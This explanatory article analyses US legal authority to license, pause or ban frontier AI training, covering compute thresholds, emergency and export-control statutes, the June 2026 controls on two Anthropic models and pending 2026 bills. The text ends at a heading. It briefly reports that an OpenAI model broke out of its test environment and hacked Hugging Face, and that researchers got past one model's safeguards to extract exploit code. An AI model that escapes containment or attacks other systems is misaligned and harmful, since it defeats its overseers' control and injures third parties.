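# Legal authority to license or pause AI training and to restrict public-sector AI

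## Licences, pauses and bans, and the public bodies they may affect

The law can restrict artificial intelligence (AI) while a developer is building a system, when the developer releases it, or once people use it. Developers create the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, through training runs that last weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. A training run is a calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model predicts its training data well. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed requiring official permission for large training runs, allowing governments to halt them, and making some uses of AI illegal.

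Proposals to license, pause or ban AI are usually aimed at companies, but governments also build, buy and supervise AI systems. A defence department, a national laboratory, a state university and a city police force are all public bodies, but they answer to different superiors and have different legal protections, so a law that binds a company may not apply to any of them. Whether a restriction is binding therefore depends on the powers of whoever imposes it and the legal position of whoever it is meant to cover.

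### When each measure acts

A training licence is official permission that a developer must hold before starting a training run above a set size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out the basic scheme, in which only developers who submit to oversight get authorisation to train potentially risky systems.

A training pause, or moratorium, is a legal order or rule that temporarily stops some or all training runs. It can prevent new runs from starting and interrupt those already under way.

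A deployment ban forbids releasing an AI system or using it for a stated purpose. If a city bans its police from using face recognition, for example, companies can still train face recognition models.

The word "licence" can be ambiguous here, because a government can license things other than training. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes between licensing AI hardware, the creation of models and their dissemination. A hardware licence takes effect before training, since a developer without chips cannot train a large model. The MONITOR Act, one of the bills before Congress in December 2026, would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply later still. It would require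 developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

Most existing frontier AI laws require less than a licence. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes a set size or is expected to, as PPC Land explained in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer does not have to wait for a reply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

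A licensing system can also arise without a licensing law, when a review is voluntary on paper but developers cannot safely refuse it. This is usually called de facto licensing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review was by then voluntary in name only. The law firm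 Ropes & Gray had also warned, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that companies could come to feel bound to follow the voluntary process. In these cases, de facto licensing affected access to finished models, not training.

### Compute thresholds

A licensing law has to specify which training runs it covers. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate how much computation its training will take. A law can therefore use a compute threshold, which is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (often written FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the justification for these thresholds is scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more computation tend to perform better.

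The usual estimate for a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate how to correct the error. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

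The European Commission's worked example fits the formula. In it, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens come to 7.5 × 10²² operations, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers may also start from the hardware and track how long their chips ran, as the law firm BCLP noted in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips count as 6.5 × 10²³ operations. This implies the chips ran at about half their rated maximum speed, which is reasonable because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

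Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has a trillion parameters but 32 billion active ones, according to posts by the research group Epoch AI that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Training a model of that design on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the first result, although both could be called trillion-parameter models.

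That difference determines which laws apply. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is 20% above the American threshold and 12 times the European one, while the run with 32 billion active parameters falls below both.

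Compute thresholds also become outdated as training runs grow. The Biden order was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, the order's main threshold, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the order ended. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional runs will cover much of the industry unless regulators raise it.

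Developers can also get around a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos list several ways, such as fine-tuning (further training) a model that is just below the threshold. The Biden order did not clearly count fine-tuning, and they recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. A harder problem is that a developer can train a smaller model and let it compute for longer each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of computation for answering reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of roughly 100. Within limits, a developer could therefore match the model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations with a training run of about 10²⁴ and stay below both thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to computation after training. Regulators also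 have to rely on the totals developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of checking them.

Thresholds are still useful, though they work better as a first filter than as a definition of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats them as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure, which seems fair.

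A threshold on training compute can trigger either a licence requirement or a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. It calls a threshold "strict" if training above it is forbidden and "regulated" if training above it needs a licence or monitoring. One proposal regulates training runs from 10²² operations and forbids them from 10²⁴. Two others regulate runs from 10²⁵ and forbid them from 10²⁷. The four strict limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so people who agree that large training runs should stop may disagree about which runs count as large.

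### Public bodies as developers, customers and regulators

A national laboratory or state university that trains a model on its own supercomputer is a developer, and it needs a licence like any company if a licensing law covers it. A pause that applies only to commercial training could move the work to these public institutions instead of stopping it.

Far more public bodies buy AI models than train them. Executive Order 14409 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to help federal agencies and state and local authorities get access to cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Deployment bans mostly affect public bodies as customers, because a police force or a welfare office seldom trains a large model but may well want to use one.

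Public bodies also regulate AI, and one department can be both regulator and customer. Under the same order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is part of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), which has a contract with OpenAI for AI services on classified systems. A law under which "the government may restrict" a model therefore leaves open which part of the government has that power, and whether that part wants to use the model itself.

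### Which legal instrument prevails

A constitution creates the institutions of government and limits their powers. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, courts refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution. The United Kingdom has no single written constitution, and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. An agency rule, or regulation, is binding text that a government agency issues under a power given by statute, and it is invalid if it goes beyond that power.

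An executive order is a US president's written direction to federal agencies. It needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute and cannot override either, and a later president can revoke it. It usually cannot repeal an agency rule immediately. The president can tell the agency to begin repealing the rule, but the rule stands until the agency has done so. A contract term ranks below these other forms of authority, binding only the parties who agreed to it and yielding to valid law.

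A federation adds a second ranking to this one. In the United States, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, including state constitutions.

Statutes, executive orders and regulations often work as a chain, as they do under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defence. The Institute for Law & AI traced how Congress gave the president power to put defence contracts first, how the president delegated it to six agencies through Executive Order 13603, and how agency regulations then ranked the contracts. A company that puts a rated contract ahead of its other orders is obeying the regulations, but their force comes from the statute. If Congress repealed the statute, the president could not keep the system going by signing another order.

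The ranking also explains how the events of June 2026 could follow an order that disclaimed licensing. Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in the section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as a stark contradiction of that sentence. That may be right politically, but legally the sentence limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. The order could not have settled whether existing law gave the Commerce Department enough authority.

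### Regulating a public body and instructing one's own staff

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Newspapers, companies and state governments can ignore the order because its authority rests on the president's position as the superior of federal agency staff.

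Regulation rests on the power to make law for others. When a legislature regulates a public body, the body must comply whatever its superiors would prefer, and a new president or minister cannot simply withdraw the duty. The Biden order involved both regulation and instructions within government. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the order as applying primarily to government. But the president also instructed the Commerce Department, which then used its powers under the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their training runs.

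The difference between an instruction and a statute matters most when somebody disobeys. An official who ignores an instruction may face discipline, but outsiders usually cannot sue, and Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no right enforceable against the United States. A statute can give a regulator or a citizen the right to sue, but it faces legal obstacles that an instruction does not. Sovereign immunity protects governments from being sued or fined without their consent. Courts may also apply a clear statement rule, which means they will not give a law a certain effect, such as binding the government, unless its text plainly says so.

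An official can give binding instructions only to bodies within their chain of command. A president can forbid the army to use a model but cannot give orders to a state university, and a governor cannot give orders to a federal laboratory. The table shows who might bind whom.

| Who acts on whom | Usual instrument | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature over companies | Statute, with agency rules under it | Constitutional rights; in the US, also the limited powers of Congress |
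| President over companies | Powers that a statute has already granted | No general power to make law |
| Legislature over its own executive | Statute or conditions on spending | Clear statement rules; the president's own constitutional powers |
| Federal government over states | Statute that displaces state law (preemption); conditions on grants | Congress may not order states to make or enforce laws (the anti-commandeering rule) |
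| States over federal bodies | State statute | States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it (intergovernmental immunity) |
| A union over its members | EU regulation or directive | Matters that the treaties leave to members, above all national security |
| Treaties over countries | Agreement that each country joins | Consent, and the right to withdraw if the treaty grants one |

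Congress can also choose not to preempt state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main frontier AI bills of December 2026 would displace stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of them, the SAFE AI Act, describes it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as "a floor – not a ceiling". By contrast, a draft of the Great American AI Act included a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

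## What a US president can order under existing law

A US president who wants to restrict AI training without new legislation has to rely on existing powers, and the Constitution alone provides few. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the seizure was unlawful because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it.

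The debate over AI has therefore focused on three statutes, which deal with war production, foreign emergencies and exports. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed these and other existing powers to see whether they could support a full licensing system, and its short answer was "no". Still, each of the three statutes covers part of what a developer does.

### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act, one of three parts that remain, lets the president put defence contracts first and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

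Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest of the existing powers to controlling AI training itself. The Institute for Law & AI described two ways the government could use it as a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its conditions, or order the others to prioritise different work. The Institute thought either step unlikely, because recent administrations have used Title I to increase production of goods such as masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Defense Department's threat to use the act against Anthropic in 2026 was also an attempt to obtain a product rather than restrict one.

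An older precedent for restriction comes from the Korean War, when officials used Title I to limit civilian construction and save metal for weapons. But a training licence would keep chips from some developers because their models might be dangerous, not because the army needed them. The government's best argument for using Title I this way is that "national defense" now has a very wide meaning. Official guidance says agencies may use Title I to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, and people worry about frontier models for much the same reasons.

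A developer that received a Title I order could ask a federal court to rule that the order exceeded the act. Wilfully disobeying the order in the meantime is a crime, although the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. The administration invoked it for energy projects in April 2026, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported a further award, for a gas pipeline, in October. The government can attach conditions about training to this money, but they do not bind a developer that declines it. Grabow (2026) objected in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the act became a general tool of economic intervention.

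The Biden administration used the power to collect information in Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make companies report their AI training runs. Opponents argued that the act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found that argument legally dubious, but it considered the reporting duty unusual because earlier administrations had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of an industry. The power lets the government collect information about training but does not let it block training.

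Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements that the president approves, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute suggested that developers could use such an agreement to pause training or limit how fast their runs grow. The president could encourage such a pause but not impose it.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it, and Congress sometimes misses the deadline. After it lapsed on 30 September 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though existing ones continued, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explained. A defence law of December 2025 then set a new expiry date of 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law moved that date to 11 December, according to bill text of 2 August from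 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The president signed it on 2 September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but most of it will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again. The section on voluntary agreements is one of four that do not expire.

A pending House bill would extend the act to 2031 but allow Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April.

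### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

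IEEPA can cover AI training when a cloud company's customer is foreign. President Biden's 2023 order used it to direct the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' chips. IEEPA does not naturally cover an American company that trains its own model on its own chips.

The statute also contains an exception, the Berman Amendment, that bars the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block parts of President Trump's ban on TikTok. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that an AI model and its outputs are arguably informational materials too. If courts agreed, IEEPA would be a poor tool for controlling who may use a chatbot.

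In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the statute further, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The decision does not affect sanctions and licences for foreign dealings, because the statute expressly mentions licences. It matters for AI mainly because it shows that courts can still decide for themselves how broadly to read the statute's general words after a president declares an emergency.

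### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, either to any country or to certain ones. The list covers advanced chips bound for China, so the controls already limit AI training there by limiting hardware. BIS can also inform a company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence.

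"Export" here includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as an engineer on a work visa. The law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Software that a developer has published without restrictions generally falls outside the regulations, which would seem to exempt models whose weights (parameters) anybody can download.

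Companies have fewer ways to challenge these decisions in court than most other federal agency decisions. The statute exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue an agency. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its statutory powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court said the second argument rarely succeeds, comparing it to a "Hail Mary pass" in football.

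### The major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine may rule out a training licence even if a statute's words seem broad enough to allow one. Under this doctrine, courts require Congress to speak clearly if it wants to give the executive a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), about power stations, but a 2021 case is closer to a training pause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped landlords from evicting tenants across most of the country, relying on a statute that allowed "necessary" measures against disease and gave fumigation and pest extermination as examples. The Court held that the statute fell far short of authorising a nationwide moratorium.

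A training licence under Title I would have the same weakness. The president would be using general words from 1950 about allocating materials to decide which companies may develop a technology that much of the economy depends on. Courts also ask how earlier administrations used the power and whether Congress has been considering the question. Earlier uses of Title I offer little support for a licence, and bills such as the MONITOR Act suggest that at least some members of Congress think a federal approval system needs a new law.

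The government would have two plausible replies to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The first is that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it in that field or in foreign policy. The tariff case weakened this reply but did not defeat it. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine even though the president had invoked a foreign emergency, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The second reply is that an order against one developer, issued after a specific threat, is not a licensing system. A nationwide training licence without new legislation would therefore probably fail in court, but it is much harder to predict whether a court would uphold a short order against a single training run.

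### Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still under development was a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and help choose the partners who would get it next. The order disclaims mandatory licensing for the "development" of models as well as their release, so the framework cannot be the basis for a training licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

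Anthropic did take part. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government beforehand and received government approval to release it.

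On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to two of the company's models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, which in practice turned a licence requirement for foreign access into a worldwide deployment ban.

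The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress, had already asked whether the capability was unique to these models.

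The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that the letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds. One was the Export Control Reform Act's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That provision allows controls by letter, but it refers to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

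The other ground for the order was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That worry is plausible for a model that is good at hacking, but it hardly explains why the order applied worldwide, even to a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown called the worldwide requirement "without precedent".

Both grounds also apply only if using a model counts as an "export". Somebody who types a question into Fable gets an answer but does not receive the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it.

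The government's best argument is that chatting with a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival developer asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this argument because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard essay is more convincing about ordinary users, though the government would have a stronger case if it restricted access to the weights themselves.

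The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let trusted organisations on a list use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it sent another letter removing the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

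### The GPT-5.6 request, the lawsuit and the unpublished framework

OpenAI never received such an order, only the request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it released the model first to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Courts could not easily have reviewed any of this, because OpenAI had agreed to it.

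Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued over the Anthropic order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane.

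No judge therefore ruled on whether using a model is an export. The controls lasted 18 days, and a federal court usually needs much longer to decide a new question of law. The government could impose similar controls again and lift them before a judgment, although courts sometimes continue a case after the dispute ends if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling.

The voluntary framework has not clarified matters. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, but it was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers who joined could still share models with foreign governments.

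### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right have described much the same problem. The Center for American Progress argued that the president had gained control over releases without explicit authority from Congress, and that the secrecy would make it easy to favour friends and punish enemies. It conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, dismissed the order's disclaimer as worthless if models that skip the review can face severe restrictions after release. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, criticised the controls for contradicting the administration's own plan to keep AI companies free of red tape.

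Anthropic's position was narrower. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

The administration has defended the episode as a security measure that worked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. The controls were temporary and applied to named models, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards while they were in effect. The defense has some merit, because if a model could help foreign intelligence services break into American networks, few people would want the government to spend a year writing regulations before acting.

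But that defence covers only emergencies, not the secrecy of the framework for ordinary releases. Anthropic had also cooperated before release, which makes it harder to believe that the review is "voluntary". A developer that declines the review now has reason to fear an order it may be unable to challenge in time. That fear is enough to create de facto licensing of releases, even if the government would lose in court.

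### Stopping a training run inside the United States

Suppose an American company starts a large training run in Texas. It owns the chips, employs only citizens and permanent residents on the project, and has not offered the model to anyone. The Commerce Department cannot treat this run as an export, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives the technology. IEEPA, an emergency statute about foreign threats, is little more help. A government lawyer could point to the company's foreign investors, but if that were enough, IEEPA would cover most large American companies.

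Few real AI developers have such a staff, however. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observed that a deemed export can take place while the model and the user are both in the United States. Even on the Harvard Law Review essay's sceptical reading, access to model weights is probably a release of technology. An "is informed" letter about a model still in training could therefore bar the developer's foreign researchers from accessing it. This might badly delay the training run, but the remaining staff could legally continue it.

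The Defense Production Act could do more. The government could use it to place a priority order for computing time and so take over the chips the run needs, though it would need a genuine defence use for them and would have to pay. The company could resume training once it had filled the order. An order simply to stop training would have to rest on the Act's power to allocate "facilities", and the main obstacle to that is the major questions doctrine. The government might still get a pause of a few weeks, because a developer may well comply before disputing the order, as Anthropic did in June.

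The president has much firmer control over the government's own training. The president needs no emergency or special statute to tell the Secretary of Energy not to begin a training run at a national laboratory. A state university is outside that chain of command. Export controls apply to its foreign researchers as they do to a company's. But if its staff are all citizens or permanent residents, the president has no more power to stop its training run than to stop the one in Texas.

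## What Congress could enact, and the constitutional limits on it

Existing law probably does not give the government power over that Texas training run, but Congress could. If a statute plainly authorised a training licence or a pause, the major questions doctrine would not stand in the way, because it requires only that Congress grant such power clearly. The Constitution would still limit the statute. How much it limits a particular bill depends largely on whether the government's orders apply to training and how soon the developer can get a hearing before a judge.

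### The powers in the 2026 bills

| Bill | Who decides | What triggers action | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Every advanced model needs approval | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce, with a testing centre in the department | Serious and immediate danger, or failure to meet safety standards | Release; also the pace of development |
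| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Emergencies such as a loss of control | Operation of a model |

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that this was only seven weeks after the discussion draft the bill grew out of, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would displace so many state laws. Trahan's revised version avoids that problem, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three main bills. It would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards.

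The emergency power in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. To use it, the Secretary must find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that only caused a stock market crash would not qualify, because lost share value is not property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity.

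Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get permission to release a model but not to train one, so a developer could train a model for months and then fail to get permission to release it.

The SAFE AI Act goes further in regulating development. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast developers increase capabilities or restrict "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the most obvious input, so CAISI could in effect cap the size of training runs. The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt dangerous models, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

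The kill switch bill followed an incident in July in which an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day. One of the models in the incident had not been released, so rules covering only released models would miss part of the problem that prompted the bill.

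A much blunter bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop "development", which ought to include the Texas run. The company could raise two objections. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a half-finished run may not have reached that number. The bill also covers only models "made available or used" in commerce, and nobody is using this one. A court would probably reject both objections, since the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model. But Congress could easily remove the doubt by mentioning models still in training.

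Under the July bill, the Secretary first issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip that step if the risk is sufficiently imminent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. A developer that requests a hearing the day after it receives the order therefore gets a decision by day 31 and is released from the order by day 38, unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then.

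A final order needs a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. One finding can therefore support a pause of up to 135 days, including the provisional order. The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The developer can also challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Wilfully violating an order carries up to 10 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

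No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, with a narrow exception for constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer would never get an ordinary review of whether it was lawful. An order as short as the June controls on Anthropic's models would also end without that review. The Secretary would, however, have to notify Congress within three days, carry the burden of proof at the hearing, and find materially different facts before imposing a second provisional order on the same activity.

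The bill would also bar the approach that the Commerce Department took in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the "exclusive means" for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The text expressly includes the president. But an administration might avoid this limit by giving another reason for the restriction, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

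Roll Call's account of the kill switch bill mentions no time limit on shutdown orders and no special appeal procedure. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs and the other SAFE AI sponsors promise "due process". A statute does not need its own appeal procedure, because companies can challenge most final agency orders under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and ask the judge to suspend them while the case is pending. Even a bill without one would therefore leave a developer better placed than Anthropic was in June, when the APA did not apply.

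### The power to regulate commerce

Congress can pass only laws that fall within the powers the Constitution lists. To require a licence for AI training, it would rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. Whether that power covers training is the easiest of the constitutional questions. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Californians, including a patient with six plants, to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips and electricity to build something it will sell across the country is much closer to ordinary commerce.

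The Supreme Court found a limit in 2012, when it held that Congress could not use its commerce power to make people buy health insurance. That limit does not apply to a training pause, which would only forbid an activity. A kill switch requirement would force developers to build something, but only because they have chosen to enter a business that Congress may regulate.

### Free speech

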